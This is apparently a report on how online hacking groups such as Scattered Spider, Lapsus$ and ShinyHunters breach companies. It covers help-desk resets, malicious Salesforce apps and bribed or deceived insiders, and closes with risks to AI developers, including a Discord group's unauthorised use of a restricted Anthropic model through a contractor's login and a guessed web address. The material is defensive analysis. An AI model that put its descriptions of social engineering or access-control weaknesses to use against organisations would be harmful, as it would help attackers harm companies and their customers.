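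Flowers and Jubair pleaded guilty, so no jury had to hear in detail how they got into Transport for London (TfL). In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair* (2026), the judge mentioned only a combination of techniques that included social engineering and "sophisticated software". Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported a fuller account from a senior officer of Britain's National Crime Agency. The pair got incomplete login details for TfL employees from criminal marketplaces and forums. They then used social engineering to request a reset of the second authentication factor, which took "multiple attempts", and went on to gain more powerful access.

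Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack* identifies the help desk as the target of the deception. But The Stack pointed out that TfL did not publish exactly how the attackers got in, and the GLA Oversight Committee's *Cyber security at the GLA* (2026) reports that the London Assembly still found public information about the attack limited in February 2026. The evidence for the reset therefore comes largely from one unnamed officer. The officer's account is credible because it comes from the agency that ran the investigation and matches what the FBI and CISA have seen elsewhere.

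If it is right, the repeated attempts matter most. The early requests failed, so some check at TfL was working. But several failed resets should be a warning, and nobody connected them in time to stop the one that succeeded.

CTV News reported that TfL discovered the attack on 1 September, a day after it began. The intruders still had access two days later. They lost it only when TfL cut off all remote access to its systems and disconnected them from the internet, which the judge called "extreme and desperate measures". TfL was better prepared than most companies because it had rehearsed for cyberattacks shortly beforehand, and the National Crime Agency thought its quick response had probably limited the damage.

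Trains and buses kept running, but 148 systems stopped working, according to the National Crime Agency. Disabled passengers couldn't use the booking service for Dial-a-Ride buses, and children couldn't apply for discount travel cards. All 27,000 employees had to go to a TfL office to reset their passwords. This was slow and expensive, but it makes sense once impostors have obtained a reset remotely, because a company can't be sure who is asking for the next one unless they come in person.

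The cost estimates differ mostly because they cover different things. The judge put the repair work at about £25 million, not counting protection against future attacks. The National Crime Agency gave £29 million for losses and recovery. TfL reported another £10 million in lost income, which brings the total to the "almost £40m" reported in Computer Weekly. The number of customers whose data the intruders reached is less certain, with published figures between seven and ten million.

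Accounts of the case also give a much larger figure, £56 billion, which is the prosecution's upper estimate of the damage to the British economy if the attackers had shut down the transport network. The danger had some basis, since the CPS's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each* cites chats in which the two suggested that they would "nuke access". But the judge called the figure "highly speculative" and noted that such consequences had neither happened nor been intended. The National Crime Agency repeated the figure in its press release that same day. A company estimating what such an attack might cost should start from the tens of millions that TfL actually lost.

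Scattered Spider went on to attack Marks & Spencer and the other British retailers in 2025, then turned to retailers, insurers and aviation companies in North America, according to Computer Weekly (2025). Police arrested Flowers and Jubair over the British retail attacks too, but their guilty pleas did not cover those attacks, so the sentencing did not establish how anyone got into the retailers' systems.

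### The Salesforce thefts of 2025

Breaking into TfL took several attempts at a reset, then days of work inside one organisation's network. The callers who tricked employees of Salesforce's customers into connecting a malicious app could repeat their method at one company after another. They took more than a billion records, but a record may be only one line about one customer, and a person can appear in many of them, so the number of records is not the number of victims.

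This method skips most of the steps the earlier intrusions needed. The caller doesn't have to steal a password, move a phone number or persuade a help desk to reset anything. The employee logs in properly, with a hardware key if the company uses them, and then gives the app permission to read the company's records. The rule about who may approve a new app fails to prevent this, and an employee who connects software to Salesforce as part of the job may not see the request as a security decision.

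The companies all used Salesforce, so the callers could reuse what they had learned from one victim on the next. Salesforce kept each company's customer records in one place, so the callers didn't need to study the company's network or search its files for passwords. An app that an employee approves during such a call can keep its access after the call ends, and resetting the employee's password may not remove it.

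## How are employees and contractors recruited?

An insider is an employee or contractor whose legitimate access is used against the organisation, with or without the insider's knowledge. A hardware key stops a stranger with a stolen password, but not an employee who logs in properly and copies data for someone else.

Insiders end up helping online groups in four ways. Attackers deceive some, such as the Twitter employees who gave their logins to callers posing as the IT department. They pay others and threaten others. An insider may also already belong to the group and share things from work as people do with friends.

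Deception, bribery and blackmail call for different safeguards. Deceived employees still want to protect the company, so training helps them, as do logins they can't give away by mistake. Neither measure stops a bribed employee, who can complete the training and log in as usual. Dismissing and prosecuting insiders may deter others from taking bribes, but it also gives blackmail victims a reason to keep quiet.

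These cases look similar during the theft, because in each one someone is using a genuine account to open files it has permission to open. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggested that defending against impostors may require the same kind of prevention and detection as defending against disloyal staff. A company may not know which kind of insider it had until it talks to the employee.

### What a bribe costs

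Some of the attackers that the Board studied paid employees and contractors to hand over passwords, approve login prompts, or do the work themselves inside the company's systems. Lapsus$ advertised for such people, offering as much as $20,000 a week to insiders at several phone companies who would carry out SIM swaps.

That rate would come to more than a million dollars a year. But it was the top of an advertised range, and the Board did not report that anyone received it. The lowest prices the Board heard of were $500 to $1,000, which a security researcher said some phone shop employees, known as "innies", had taken to perform SIM swaps.

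The two prices were probably for different things. A weekly payment would have bought continuing access, which a group could use to move one number after another. An attacker who wants one particular person's number needs only a shop employee who is willing to move it. The Board also noted that these shop jobs tend to pay little and involve little vetting, that some of the staff are juveniles, and that no one tracks staff who move between companies. The risk of losing such a job may not deter them much.

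Better pay might help against a $500 bribe, but no employer can match $20,000 a week for everyone with useful access. A company has more control over what a bribed employee can do. If a second employee, picked at random by the system, has to approve moving a phone number, the attacker must bribe two people without knowing in advance who the second will be. The Board pointed to banks, whose staff also need customers' personal data to do their jobs, as a model for stronger controls on insiders.

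### Public adverts

Unlike most criminals, Lapsus$ looked for corrupt employees openly, on the same Telegram channel where its followers voted on targets. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters announced in October 2025 that it would stop until 2026. By November it was back on a new Telegram channel, offering money to insiders, according to *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters Announce Return* (2025), a brief by ZeroFox, a security firm that monitors such channels.

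The group did not want applicants who worked in healthcare, at companies with less than $500 million in revenue, or at organisations in Russia, China, North Korea or Belarus. It was most interested in phone companies, large software and gaming companies, call-centre operators and firms that host other companies' servers. ZeroFox judged that the group wanted access that would let it run administrators' commands, read configuration files or connect to the network from outside.

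These conditions make commercial sense because a company with high revenue can pay a larger ransom, and access to a call-centre operator or hosting firm can give access to many other companies. The largest AI developers would qualify easily. A small firm that labels data for them might not, although the group could ignore its own revenue limit.

Advertising openly costs almost nothing and doesn't need to persuade many people. If one employee in 10,000 would accept, a company with 50,000 employees would have five who would. The targets can read the advert too, but approaching a named employee privately is riskier for the attacker, because an honest employee will report it. Honest employees ignore a public advert, and those willing to accept come forward by themselves.

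The same month, screenshots of internal systems at the security company CrowdStrike appeared on a Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters channel. CrowdStrike said that in October it had dismissed the employee who shared them, and that nobody had breached its systems. The case shows that even companies that sell protection against these groups are vulnerable to them. It also shows a limit of software that detects file copying, since an employee can photograph a screen with a phone instead.

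A company's best response to such adverts may be to make reporting easy and worthwhile. An employee who gets a private offer has information the security team wants, including what the attackers are looking for. A reward for reporting the offer could be larger than many of the bribes and still cost far less than a breach.

### The bribery of Coinbase's support staff

In May 2025 someone emailed Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, and threatened to publish information about its customers unless it paid $20 million. Coinbase refused (Fortune, 2025). The extortionists had apparently paid several support workers outside the United States to collect the information from their work systems. Coinbase said at the time that it did not know who the extortionists were. Later that month Fortune (2025) linked the theft to teenagers in the Com.

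The breach notice published by the Maine Attorney General (2025) lists 69,461 affected customers and gives the cause as "Insider wrongdoing".

The bribed workers only had to supply customer records. Criminals used the records to pose as Coinbase employees and persuade customers to transfer their cryptocurrency. A caller who already knows a customer's details is easier to mistake for a real employee. Coinbase did not disclose how many of the 69,461 customers made transfers, but it promised to reimburse those who did.

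Coinbase first estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million. In its third-quarter report, Coinbase (2025) put the losses for the first nine months of the year at $354.6 million, made up of customer reimbursements and direct legal costs. This is nearly 18 times the ransom, and about $5,100 for each customer whose data the workers took. Paying the ransom would probably not have prevented most of these losses. It would have bought a promise not to publish the data, but criminals were already using the data to defraud customers.

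The $354.6 million may leave out some of the cost. Coinbase's spending on customer support more than doubled over the same nine months, from $79 million to $170 million. The company attributed the increase to a need for more capacity and to service improvements, and did not say how much of it was related to the theft.

Accounts differ on when the thefts began and who took part. The breach notice dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025. Fortune (2025) later reported an allegation that the thefts had started in September 2024 at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that supplied some of Coinbase's support staff. TaskUs said it had found only two employees who stole customer data. It also alleged that some of Coinbase's own employees were involved, but gave no details. Coinbase at first cut ties only with the individual workers, but later ended its relationship with TaskUs.

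The official date of discovery is also a little misleading, because Coinbase's own monitoring had caught support workers looking at data without a business reason in the months before the ransom demand. The company dismissed them immediately. But from the outside, a bribed worker looks like a nosy one, and dismissing workers one at a time doesn't reveal that the same people are bribing them all. An employer that finds a support worker reading records without a reason should probably ask who else might be doing it and whether anyone has offered the staff money.

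Limits on volume alone might not have caught the rest. If ten workers had shared the job over the four and a half months between the two official dates, each would have needed to copy about 50 records a day, and a busy support worker may open that many anyway. A system that opens a customer's record only while that customer has a request waiting would be harder to get around, because a bribed worker could copy only the records of people who asked for help.

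### Threats against staff

There is much less evidence about coerced insiders. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded from attackers' public comments and from interviews with targeted organisations that attackers can deceive, coerce or bribe phone-company staff. It gave examples of deception and bribery but none of coercion.

Coercion may be rare, since bribes are cheap and blackmail takes work. It may also be underreported, because victims who gave in would have to reveal both the compromising material and what they did for the blackmailer. These groups have the means to coerce people. For example, information from a forged emergency data request could help them take over a person's online accounts, find private photos and use them for extortion. Members of Extortion Com, who mostly target children, could target a junior administrator instead.

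Bribery can also turn into coercion. After one payment, the attacker can threaten to tell the employer, and the second favour may cost nothing.

Background checks do little to prevent blackmail, because the attackers may create the embarrassing material themselves or steal it long after the person was hired. Employees need someone other than their direct manager to report to, and some assurance that reporting a threat promptly won't get them fired. Requiring two people for a sensitive action also helps, because an employee who truthfully can't do what the blackmailer demands is not worth blackmailing.

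### Jack Teixeira and his friends on Discord

The best-documented insider with loyalties to an online group is Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained an intelligence unit's classified workstations. He had a top-secret clearance for this work, but his duties did not include studying the intelligence on the computers. He did not work with hackers. From January 2022 he shared classified information on Discord, where he belonged to a small group of online friends.

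According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (2024), Teixeira ran hundreds of searches for documents unrelated to his duties. He typed some of what he found into the chat and posted images of hundreds of documents, nearly all still bearing their classification markings. Other users then passed the information on. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty to six counts of keeping and transmitting national defence information, and in November 2024, when he was 22, a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

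Teixeira told the FBI that he leaked the documents partly for his ego and to impress online friends, and partly to correct what he saw as false accounts of the war in Ukraine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air National Guardsman Teixeira Gets 15 Years for ‘Exceptionally Grave’ Leak* (2024). Prosecutors emphasised his wish to impress his friends, but in an interview after his sentencing, described in The Boston Globe's *Teixeira says he would leak military secrets again*, he emphasised the war, saying "I wanted people to know exactly what was going on."

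The prosecutors' explanation fits Teixeira's behaviour better. He spent over a year showing the documents to people in a chat group, when he could have sent them to a newspaper if he wanted to correct the public record. But he could have had both motives, since knowing what is really happening in a war can impress people.

Standard vetting would have had trouble detecting either motive. Investigators look for debts because a person who needs money may accept a bribe, and for foreign ties because a foreign government may appeal to a person's loyalties or threaten relatives abroad. Both checks are meant to find people an outsider could recruit. In this case no outsider needed to offer money or apply pressure, because the insider already had an audience and got its attention by sharing the documents.

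An employer could ask applicants about their online friends, but that would not distinguish future leakers like Jack Teixeira from everyone else, because a great many young people who are good with computers spend their evenings on Discord with people whose names they don't know. Vetting also happens at one point in time, and Teixeira received his clearance in 2021, before he had leaked anything.

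He showed warning signs at work. His superiors told him once to stop taking notes on classified intelligence and another time to stop what they called "deep dives" into it, but he kept his clearance and carried on.

The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* summarises the findings of an Inspector General investigation separate from the criminal case. People in the unit knew that the airman was looking for intelligence he didn't need and failed to take proper action, but the investigation found no evidence that his chain of supervisors knew he was sharing it. It also found that night shifts lacked supervision, that the rules for reporting security incidents were inconsistent, and that nobody had passed on results from the field investigation for security clearances.

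The unit had confused access to a classified system with a reason to read what was on it, and this finding applies well beyond the military. Teixeira was cleared for top-secret material in general, so no technical barrier stopped his searches. A technician who repairs workstations rarely needs to search the documents stored on the network, and it should be possible to allow the repairs without allowing the searches.

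The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. It removed the wing's commander, permanently removed two other commanders it had already suspended, and gave the intelligence group's work to other organisations. These penalties were much harsher than the warnings Teixeira had received. They may have made other commanders more careful, but the unit could have prevented much of the leak with very little effort by suspending his access after the second warning.

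### Why contractors are a weak point

Teixeira worked directly for the organisation he betrayed, and his superiors still missed their chance to stop him. When staff are outsourced, the people best placed to notice a change in their behaviour work for another company. Those people may not know which of the client's records matter most, and may have a commercial reason not to report a problem.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that outsourcing contractors often had deep access to their clients' systems and data, and sometimes had weaker defences. Many contractors' employees went through different hiring and risk checks from the clients' own. Some organisations that spoke to the Board had never included their contractors in their risk management plans.

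Cost is part of the reason. Companies often outsource support work to save money, and a bribe means more to someone on a low wage. A few hundred dollars might be a month's pay or more for support workers in some countries. The client saves money every year and can easily ignore the risk until someone exploits it. The Board warned that saving money this way on sensitive work may not fit an organisation's threat model.

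Most of the contracts the Board heard about did not clearly set out who was responsible for preventing a breach and what each party had to do after one. Clients had few ways to check whether a contractor met their security standards or to hold it to account. In a survey the Board cited, only 34% of respondents believed a supplier would tell them about a breach. After the attacks, some clients took the work back in-house, while others slowly pushed their contractors towards better security.

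The public argument between Coinbase and TaskUs is unsurprising, since each company had reason to place more of the blame on the other. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. A contract that gives the client the right to see the contractor's access logs would let both sides work from the same evidence, though it would not prevent a bribe.

A contractor can expose its client to a breach even if none of its employees are corrupt. In October 2026 the FBI removed a contractor after a ShinyHunters-linked breach of its jobs website. Ahmed (2026), in *FBI Removes Accenture Contractor Over ShinyHunters Job Site Data Breach*, reported that Reuters' sources identified the contractor as the consultancy Accenture and said the breach involved an unpatched Oracle PeopleSoft system. Better vetting of the contractor's staff would not have helped, so a client has to know how its contractors maintain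 their systems as well as whom they employ.

### What this means for AI companies

AI developers use contractors for customer support, as Coinbase did, and for work closer to their models. Data labellers write and grade training examples. Evaluators test what a new model can do, often before its release. Security testers try to break into the developer's systems or get around a model's safeguards. Contractors have already featured in two incidents involving online groups: the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview and a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies experts for AI training.

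Each job exposes something different. A bribed support worker could copy customers' conversations, which may be more useful for blackmail than the account records at Coinbase. A labeller could leak a project's instructions, revealing what the developer is working on, or deliberately submit bad examples. An evaluator may have access to a model that the public cannot use, and could quickly share that login with a friend. This may be hard to detect, because no files are taken and the friend's questions come from an authorised account.

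For a restricted model, an insider who already belongs to an online group may be a bigger worry than one who wants money. Access to a model that almost nobody else has tried is something to show off, and sharing it can feel harmless because the model itself stays where it was. An evaluator who would never sell a customer database might let a few friends try a new model for an evening. Contractors should be told in training that this counts as a breach, because some may not think of it as one.

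Security testers are especially hard to screen. Developers want people who know how hackers think, and many of them learned it in the kinds of chat groups where the Com recruits. Rejecting everyone with a history in those groups would exclude some of the best testers. A developer can ask about past conduct and check references, but it will have to rely more on limiting what each tester can access.

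Monitoring is also harder than at Coinbase, where a support worker who opened a record without a reason stood out. A security tester who asks a model how to break into a bank may be doing assigned work, so the tester's prompts are a poor guide to whether the account is being misused. Developers can learn more by checking whether the login comes from the contractor's registered device, whether two people seem to be using the account at once, and whether the work matches an open assignment.

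Some of this conflicts with the purpose of outside evaluation, because a developer that reads every test could prepare its model for them, and the evaluator may not want that. The two could agree that the developer records devices, times and volumes, while the evaluator keeps the content of its tests and checks it for misuse. The evaluator would then hold the more revealing evidence, so the contract should specify how quickly it must report anything suspicious and when the developer may see the records.

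Many labelling projects also involve more than one company. A developer may hire a firm that hires freelancers, who work from home on their own computers. The developer may then have no direct way of knowing who is doing the work. That risk may be acceptable for routine labelling of public text, but for work on an unreleased model, the developer should insist on knowing each worker's name and be able to revoke one person's access without waiting for the contractor.

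## What do members want, and do arrests stop them?

Amateur online collectives attract people who want money or admiration. The extortionists behind the Coinbase theft demanded $20 million, while Jack Teixeira leaked secrets largely to impress his friends. One attack can serve both motives. If a famous company refuses to pay, publishing its source code lets a group punish the company and show off.

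It is therefore hard to tell from outside what a group wants. A defender still has reason to try, because a company can at least consider paying an attacker who wants money, but it has little to offer one who wants an audience.

### Money

Many security researchers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the groups it studied were mainly after money. They pointed to sales of stolen data, ransom demands, cryptocurrency theft and, in a few cases, cryptocurrency mining.

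Krebs on Security puts the ransoms attributed to Scattered Spider at $115 million or more. In November 2026 a US court sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a British member of the group, for his part in hacking at least a dozen companies and stealing over $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals, according to the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026). The thieves hacked the companies partly to get files that helped them break into people's cryptocurrency accounts. The court that sentenced another member, Noah Urban, heard from a retired firefighter and from someone who had lost money saved for fertility treatment, Claims Journal (2025) reported.

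Lapsus$ said publicly that profit was its only motive, but the researchers who studied it disagreed about whether to believe this. It rarely followed up its demands, and much of the extortion the Board catalogued was badly run. Attackers sent one company several demands with different amounts and deadlines while also auctioning its source code. They emailed executives at another company, who ignored them, and nothing more happened. They put a ransom note on a media company's website without naming a sum, which would be odd if they only wanted money.

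But inept extortion is weak evidence that the attackers didn't want to be paid, because a 16-year-old may want a ransom without knowing how to negotiate one. Lapsus$ also had an easier way to make money, which was hijacking the phone numbers of BT/EE customers. The evidence fits a group that made money from individuals and attacked big companies partly for reasons other than money.

### Reputation, amusement, ideology and curiosity

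Researchers told the Board that Lapsus$ gained credibility among other criminals by attacking and publicly shaming well-known companies. A victim is more likely to pay a group it has heard of, so reputation is hard to separate from profit as a motive.

Some groups seem to care about their reputation for its own sake. Corder reported that in September 2026 ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into the FBI's jobs website and gave the bureau a week to correct or remove what the group called false allegations in a public advisory. The advisory had described ShinyHunters as a criminal group that specialises in data breaches and extortion. The group was apparently using stolen data as leverage to change how it was described.

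Members also talk to journalists, which is risky and doesn't obviously make them money. KrebsOnSecurity learned the real name of a 21-year-old TeamPCP suspect in June 2026 and stayed in contact with him until Australian police announced his arrest in August.

Other acts look like jokes. Attackers redirected one company's website to a pornographic site for a couple of hours. The Board listed this among disruptions that may have been meant to pressure victims, but amusement seems at least as likely a motive.

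Evidence of ideological motives is rarer. Public chats suggest that Lapsus$ members radically opposed Brazil's health policies during the pandemic, which may explain why the group attacked the health ministry. The pro-Palestinian website defacements traced to Rey, the teenage administrator of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, are another possible sign. The Board could not tell whether all eight to ten members of Lapsus$ shared its mixed motives or different members were acting on their own, so it may be a mistake to look for a single motive.

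Curiosity is probably a better explanation of how people start than of why they carry on. One researcher found that a Lapsus$ member was posting on forums about breaking into networks at age 11 or 12. The Board's chair and deputy chair compared such teenagers to the hero of the 1983 film *WarGames*, a curious high school student who hacks into a US military computer. In their view, the big change since then is that curious young people now run into a huge criminal market.

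### How teenagers get in

Video games are a common way into that market, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Young players learn to write cheats from forums, and the skills also work on other software. Some games let players turn in-game currency into real money, so a child can start earning with little adult supervision. Criminals use the same forums to recruit beginners.

This account is plausible, but the research behind it is old and fairly thin. The Board's statement that adolescents can start hacking between the ages of 10 and 15 rests on a 2013 UN study. Discord, where much of the Com now meets, did not exist until 2015. The claim that games with a lot of freedom to explore lead minors into hacking comes from a 2017 paper by Britain's National Crime Agency. For much of the rest, the Board relied on news articles and interviews with unnamed researchers.

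Reasoning backwards from people who became criminals is also unreliable. Many of them cheated at games, but so did a great many children who never hacked a company, so a parent or teacher can't learn much from the cheating alone. Earning money from stolen accounts is probably a better warning sign, because most players never do it.

The Board also warned that adult criminals use minors because courts punish minors more lightly. Urban's lawyer told the court that he had made "some very poor decisions as a teenager" and that older co-conspirators had taught him. Her account gives the warning some support, though a defence lawyer has an obvious reason to say this. The judge sentenced Urban to ten years, more than prosecutors had requested, according to CyberScoop.

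Some minors run the operations themselves, although adults may well exploit others. Arion Kurtaj, an alleged leader of Lapsus$, and Thalha Jubair, who sold forged emergency data requests, both started before they were 18.

### What happened after arrests and farewells

An arrest can reduce crime by removing a skilled member or frightening the others. A group can also announce its retirement, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

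| Date | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | London police arrested seven people over Lapsus$ | The group posted again five days later, and the FBI last saw it active in September 2022 |
| June 2025 | French police arrested four alleged leaders of a hacking forum, one of them known as "ShinyHunters" | Hackers went on using the name |
| September 2025 | Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters said goodbye | A website was threatening dozens of companies by 7 October |
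| September 2025 | British police arrested Jubair and Owen Flowers | Hackers calling themselves Scattered Spider claimed attacks until early 2026 |
| July 2026 | A group calling itself Lapsus$ said it had retired | Someone announced the name's return six weeks later |
| September 2026 | Dutch police arrested a ShinyHunters suspect | ShinyHunters claimed to have breached the FBI's jobs website within about a week |

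The best evidence that arrests work comes from Lapsus$. The group announced on 29 March 2022 that it was "back from vacation", which made the police look ineffective, but it became much less public afterwards. The FBI believed the arrests had probably caused its decline. The Board was more cautious, calling the timing "noteworthy" but warning that members might have joined other groups or changed their name. Even in those cases, it argued, attacks usually pause while members regroup.

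Scattered Spider may have followed a similar course. Its name stayed in use for several months after the 2025 arrests, but by July 2026 there had been no new claims for some time, according to SecurityWeek (2026). As with Lapsus$, the lack of new claims doesn't prove that its members have stopped.

ShinyHunters is the best counterexample to the idea that arrests stop these groups. Its name stayed in use after the French arrests described in SiliconANGLE's *BreachForums leaders, including ShinyHunters and IntelBroker, arrested in France* (2025). On 8 September 2025, the Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters channel mocked the FBI and French police for "arresting the wrong person in France once again", according to the blogger Dissent. That may have been true or mere bravado, but either way the group could continue without whoever was in custody.

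After the Dutch arrest a year later, the remaining members "dramatically escalated their attacks", according to KrebsOnSecurity. They may have wanted revenge, or they may already have been planning the FBI break-in. Either way, losing one suspected member didn't immediately frighten the rest into stopping.

Closing the forums where these groups meet has had similar results. The FBI and foreign police repeatedly seized the web addresses of BreachForums, a market for stolen data, and others reopened it. Rey ran the latest version for a time.

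The groups' farewell announcements deserve even less trust than their other claims. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters said goodbye on or shortly before 11 September 2025. Less than four weeks later, Krebs on Security reported on the group's new extortion website.

Lapsus$ explained its farewell in July 2026 by saying that it had met its financial goals and easily collected many seven-figure ransoms, as quoted in Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026), a Russian news article. In the same message, the group offered a set of stolen data for $150,000, which seems at odds with that explanation.

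Members who want to leave may find it hard. In November 2025 KrebsOnSecurity asked Rey why he had just released new ransomware if he was trying to get out of the group. "Well I cant just dip like that," he answered, and said he was trying to clean up everything he was associated with. He said he had been talking to the police since at least June and had not broken into or extorted a company since September. Krebs could not verify these claims, and Rey had good reason to appear cooperative, since Krebs had just identified him and written to his father.

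### Whether prison changes the calculation

Courts have become willing to send young hackers to prison for years. Besides Buchanan's six years and Urban's ten, US courts sentenced two other defendants in their case to three years and nine months each and another to two years, according to InternetUA's *У США хакера засудили до шести років ув’язнення за крадіжку криптовалют* (2026).

Jubair and Flowers each got five and a half years for the Transport for London attack. That included a 15% reduction for pleading guilty, according to Intel 471's *Scattered Spider duo sentenced to prison over TfL hack* (2026), so the judge had started from about six and a half years. Flowers was 17 at the time but got the same sentence as his adult accomplice. In the Lapsus$ case, Kurtaj's younger co-defendant got a youth rehabilitation order. The crimes differed, so two cases do not establish a trend, but a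 teenager can no longer assume that a British court will be lenient.

The Board's 2023 finding that light penalties may not deter young offenders is therefore somewhat dated. Long sentences may not deter them much either, because the punishment comes so late. The thefts in Buchanan's case ended in April 2023, and he was sentenced three and a half years later, which is a long time to a 17-year-old. Police had also arrested Flowers earlier over the London attack and released him after questioning, according to CyberScoop. Members may learn more from hearing about a friend's release the same week than from a sentence two years later.

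Handling cases faster would take more investigators. The Board heard in 2023 that the FBI had about 22 cyber specialists posted abroad to work with foreign police. The US Justice Department had one prosecutor devoted to coordinating international operations against hackers.

Arrests probably weaken particular groups, especially small ones that depend on a few skilled people. There is much less evidence that they reduce the total number of attacks. Testing that would require counting attacks by all such groups over several years, whatever names they used. Even if arrests break up one group, another can try the same AI company's help desk next month. Arresting the thieves also doesn't retrieve files they have already published.

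### Programmes that steer young hackers away

Britain and the Netherlands have tried to reach young people before they commit serious crimes. The National Crime Agency's Cyber Choices programme teaches them, online and in person, about computer crime law and legal uses for their skills. Another British scheme, CyberFirst, offers courses and scholarships that lead to careers in security. The Dutch programme Hack_Right tries to redirect young people who are at risk of offending, or have recently begun, into security work. In 2023 the Board found no comparable programme in the United States and urged Congress to consider funding some.

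The Board called such efforts cost-effective but gave no reoffending rates. Its footnotes for that finding cite a meeting with the FBI and a newspaper article about the Dutch programme. A convincing evaluation would compare participants with similar young offenders who did not take part. Counting only how many participants do not reoffend could overstate the programme's effect, because those who agree to join may have been ready to stop anyway.

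These programmes are based on the idea that talented teenagers hack because they lack a legal outlet. This is surely true of some, but having a legal outlet didn't stop the man whom Dutch police arrested in the ShinyHunters investigation. According to Slashdot's *Dutch Police Arrest 'Reformed' Hacker In Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026), which quotes Krebs's report, he admitted at a trial in 2023 that he had been extorting companies while working for a security startup. He was also volunteering for a nonprofit that looks for software flaws. Prosecutors said the crimes had earned at least €1.5 million.

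After prison he found another security job and spoke publicly about having reformed. Six days before his arrest in September 2026, he told Krebs that he was trying "to turn his life around". His employer said he had vetted him carefully, and outside investigators have so far found no evidence that he harmed the company or its clients, according to KSL's *Dutch 'reformed hacker' arrested in ShinyHunters investigation, police and boss say*. The arrest does not prove that he reoffended, and even if he did, one relapse would be weak evidence of how many others stay out of crime.

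A measure that takes fewer resources is for police to visit a young suspect's home before they have enough evidence to prosecute, or when they would rather not. The Board found this useful because parents often don't know what their children are doing. But the parents have to believe the warning. When Krebs emailed Rey's father that his son was deeply involved in serious cybercrime, the father thought the message was a scam and forwarded it to Rey.

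### What the motives predict

A group that wants money or fame has reason to target a well-known company. Leading AI developers are rich and constantly in the news, so they suit both motives. A less famous supplier may still be attractive if it holds a famous client's data, because the attackers can name the client in their announcement.

Members with either motive also have reason to act quickly, because a rival might get in first, the company might close the route, or the police might arrest a member. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted how fast the attacks were and that some steps appeared automated. Defenders should expect such a group to copy whatever it can reach straight away, so an alert left unread over a weekend may be seen too late. The attackers may also take files without knowing what they are, and miss the most valuable ones.

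Boasting can reveal a theft that nobody had noticed, and it helps investigators identify the thieves. Rey, for example, once posted a screenshot of a scam email he had received and forgot to hide an old password in it. KrebsOnSecurity used that password to trace him to his family's computer. But such mistakes usually help catch someone only after the damage is done.

Stolen files are likely to become public whether members mainly want money or fame. An extortionist has to publish some files when a victim refuses to pay, or the next victim won't take the threat seriously. Someone who wants fame may publish them even if the victim pays. A company should therefore plan for publication before it receives a demand, and not count on a payment to prevent it.

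Thieves may also sell stolen files for far less than they are worth. Attackers who stole a well-known game's source code asked for at least $10,000, a tiny fraction of what such a game costs to make. A teenager who stole an AI developer's research might set a similarly low price.

Someone who is only curious to try a model that the public can't use has no reason to demand a ransom or publish anything. Boasting would put their access at risk, so they have good reason to keep quiet and behave like an ordinary user. A company that waits for a threat or a leak to reveal an intrusion could miss them.

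## What have online groups already taken from AI developers?

In April 2026, a few people from a private Discord channel used one of Anthropic's restricted models for about two weeks. No one has reported a ransom demand or a leak, and Anthropic appears to have found out only because someone outside the company told it. This is the best-documented case of an online group getting into a leading developer's restricted model, although much of the public information comes from the group itself.

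### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. In tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). It also wrote working programs to exploit them. One evening, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for ways to run code on other people's machines, and they had working attacks by morning.

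Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase got access first, along with about 40 other organisations. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* pointed out that CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, was not included, so some Discord users had the model before the agency.

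### How the group got in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the case public on 21 April. The reporters relied on one person familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The group's members belonged to a Discord channel that looks for information about unreleased AI models, according to a Verge report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). They gained access on 7 April, the day of the announcement.

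SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and so already had a working login. The group found the model by guessing its web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models.

Accounts differ on how the members knew the pattern. The Next Web said they were familiar with Anthropic's other addresses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote that they based the guess on information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, the AI training company. Both could be true, since people who collect news of unreleased models would probably have read a leak about them.

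A secret web address is weak protection because engineers name things consistently so that colleagues can find them, and anyone who has seen a few addresses can often guess another. A correct guess is harmless if the system checks, at each request, whether the account may use that model. If the reports are right, that check was missing or too permissive. The login identified its owner as a contractor, but apparently nothing limited the contractor to the models they had been hired to test.

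David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He is likely right that each added partner raises the risk. But the leak reportedly came through a contractor, and having fewer partners would not have prevented it.

### What is known only from the group

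The anonymous source said the group had used Mythos regularly since 7 April, though not for cybersecurity. Tech Brew, quoting Bloomberg's report, said the members had been "building simple websites". The members described themselves as curious and claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

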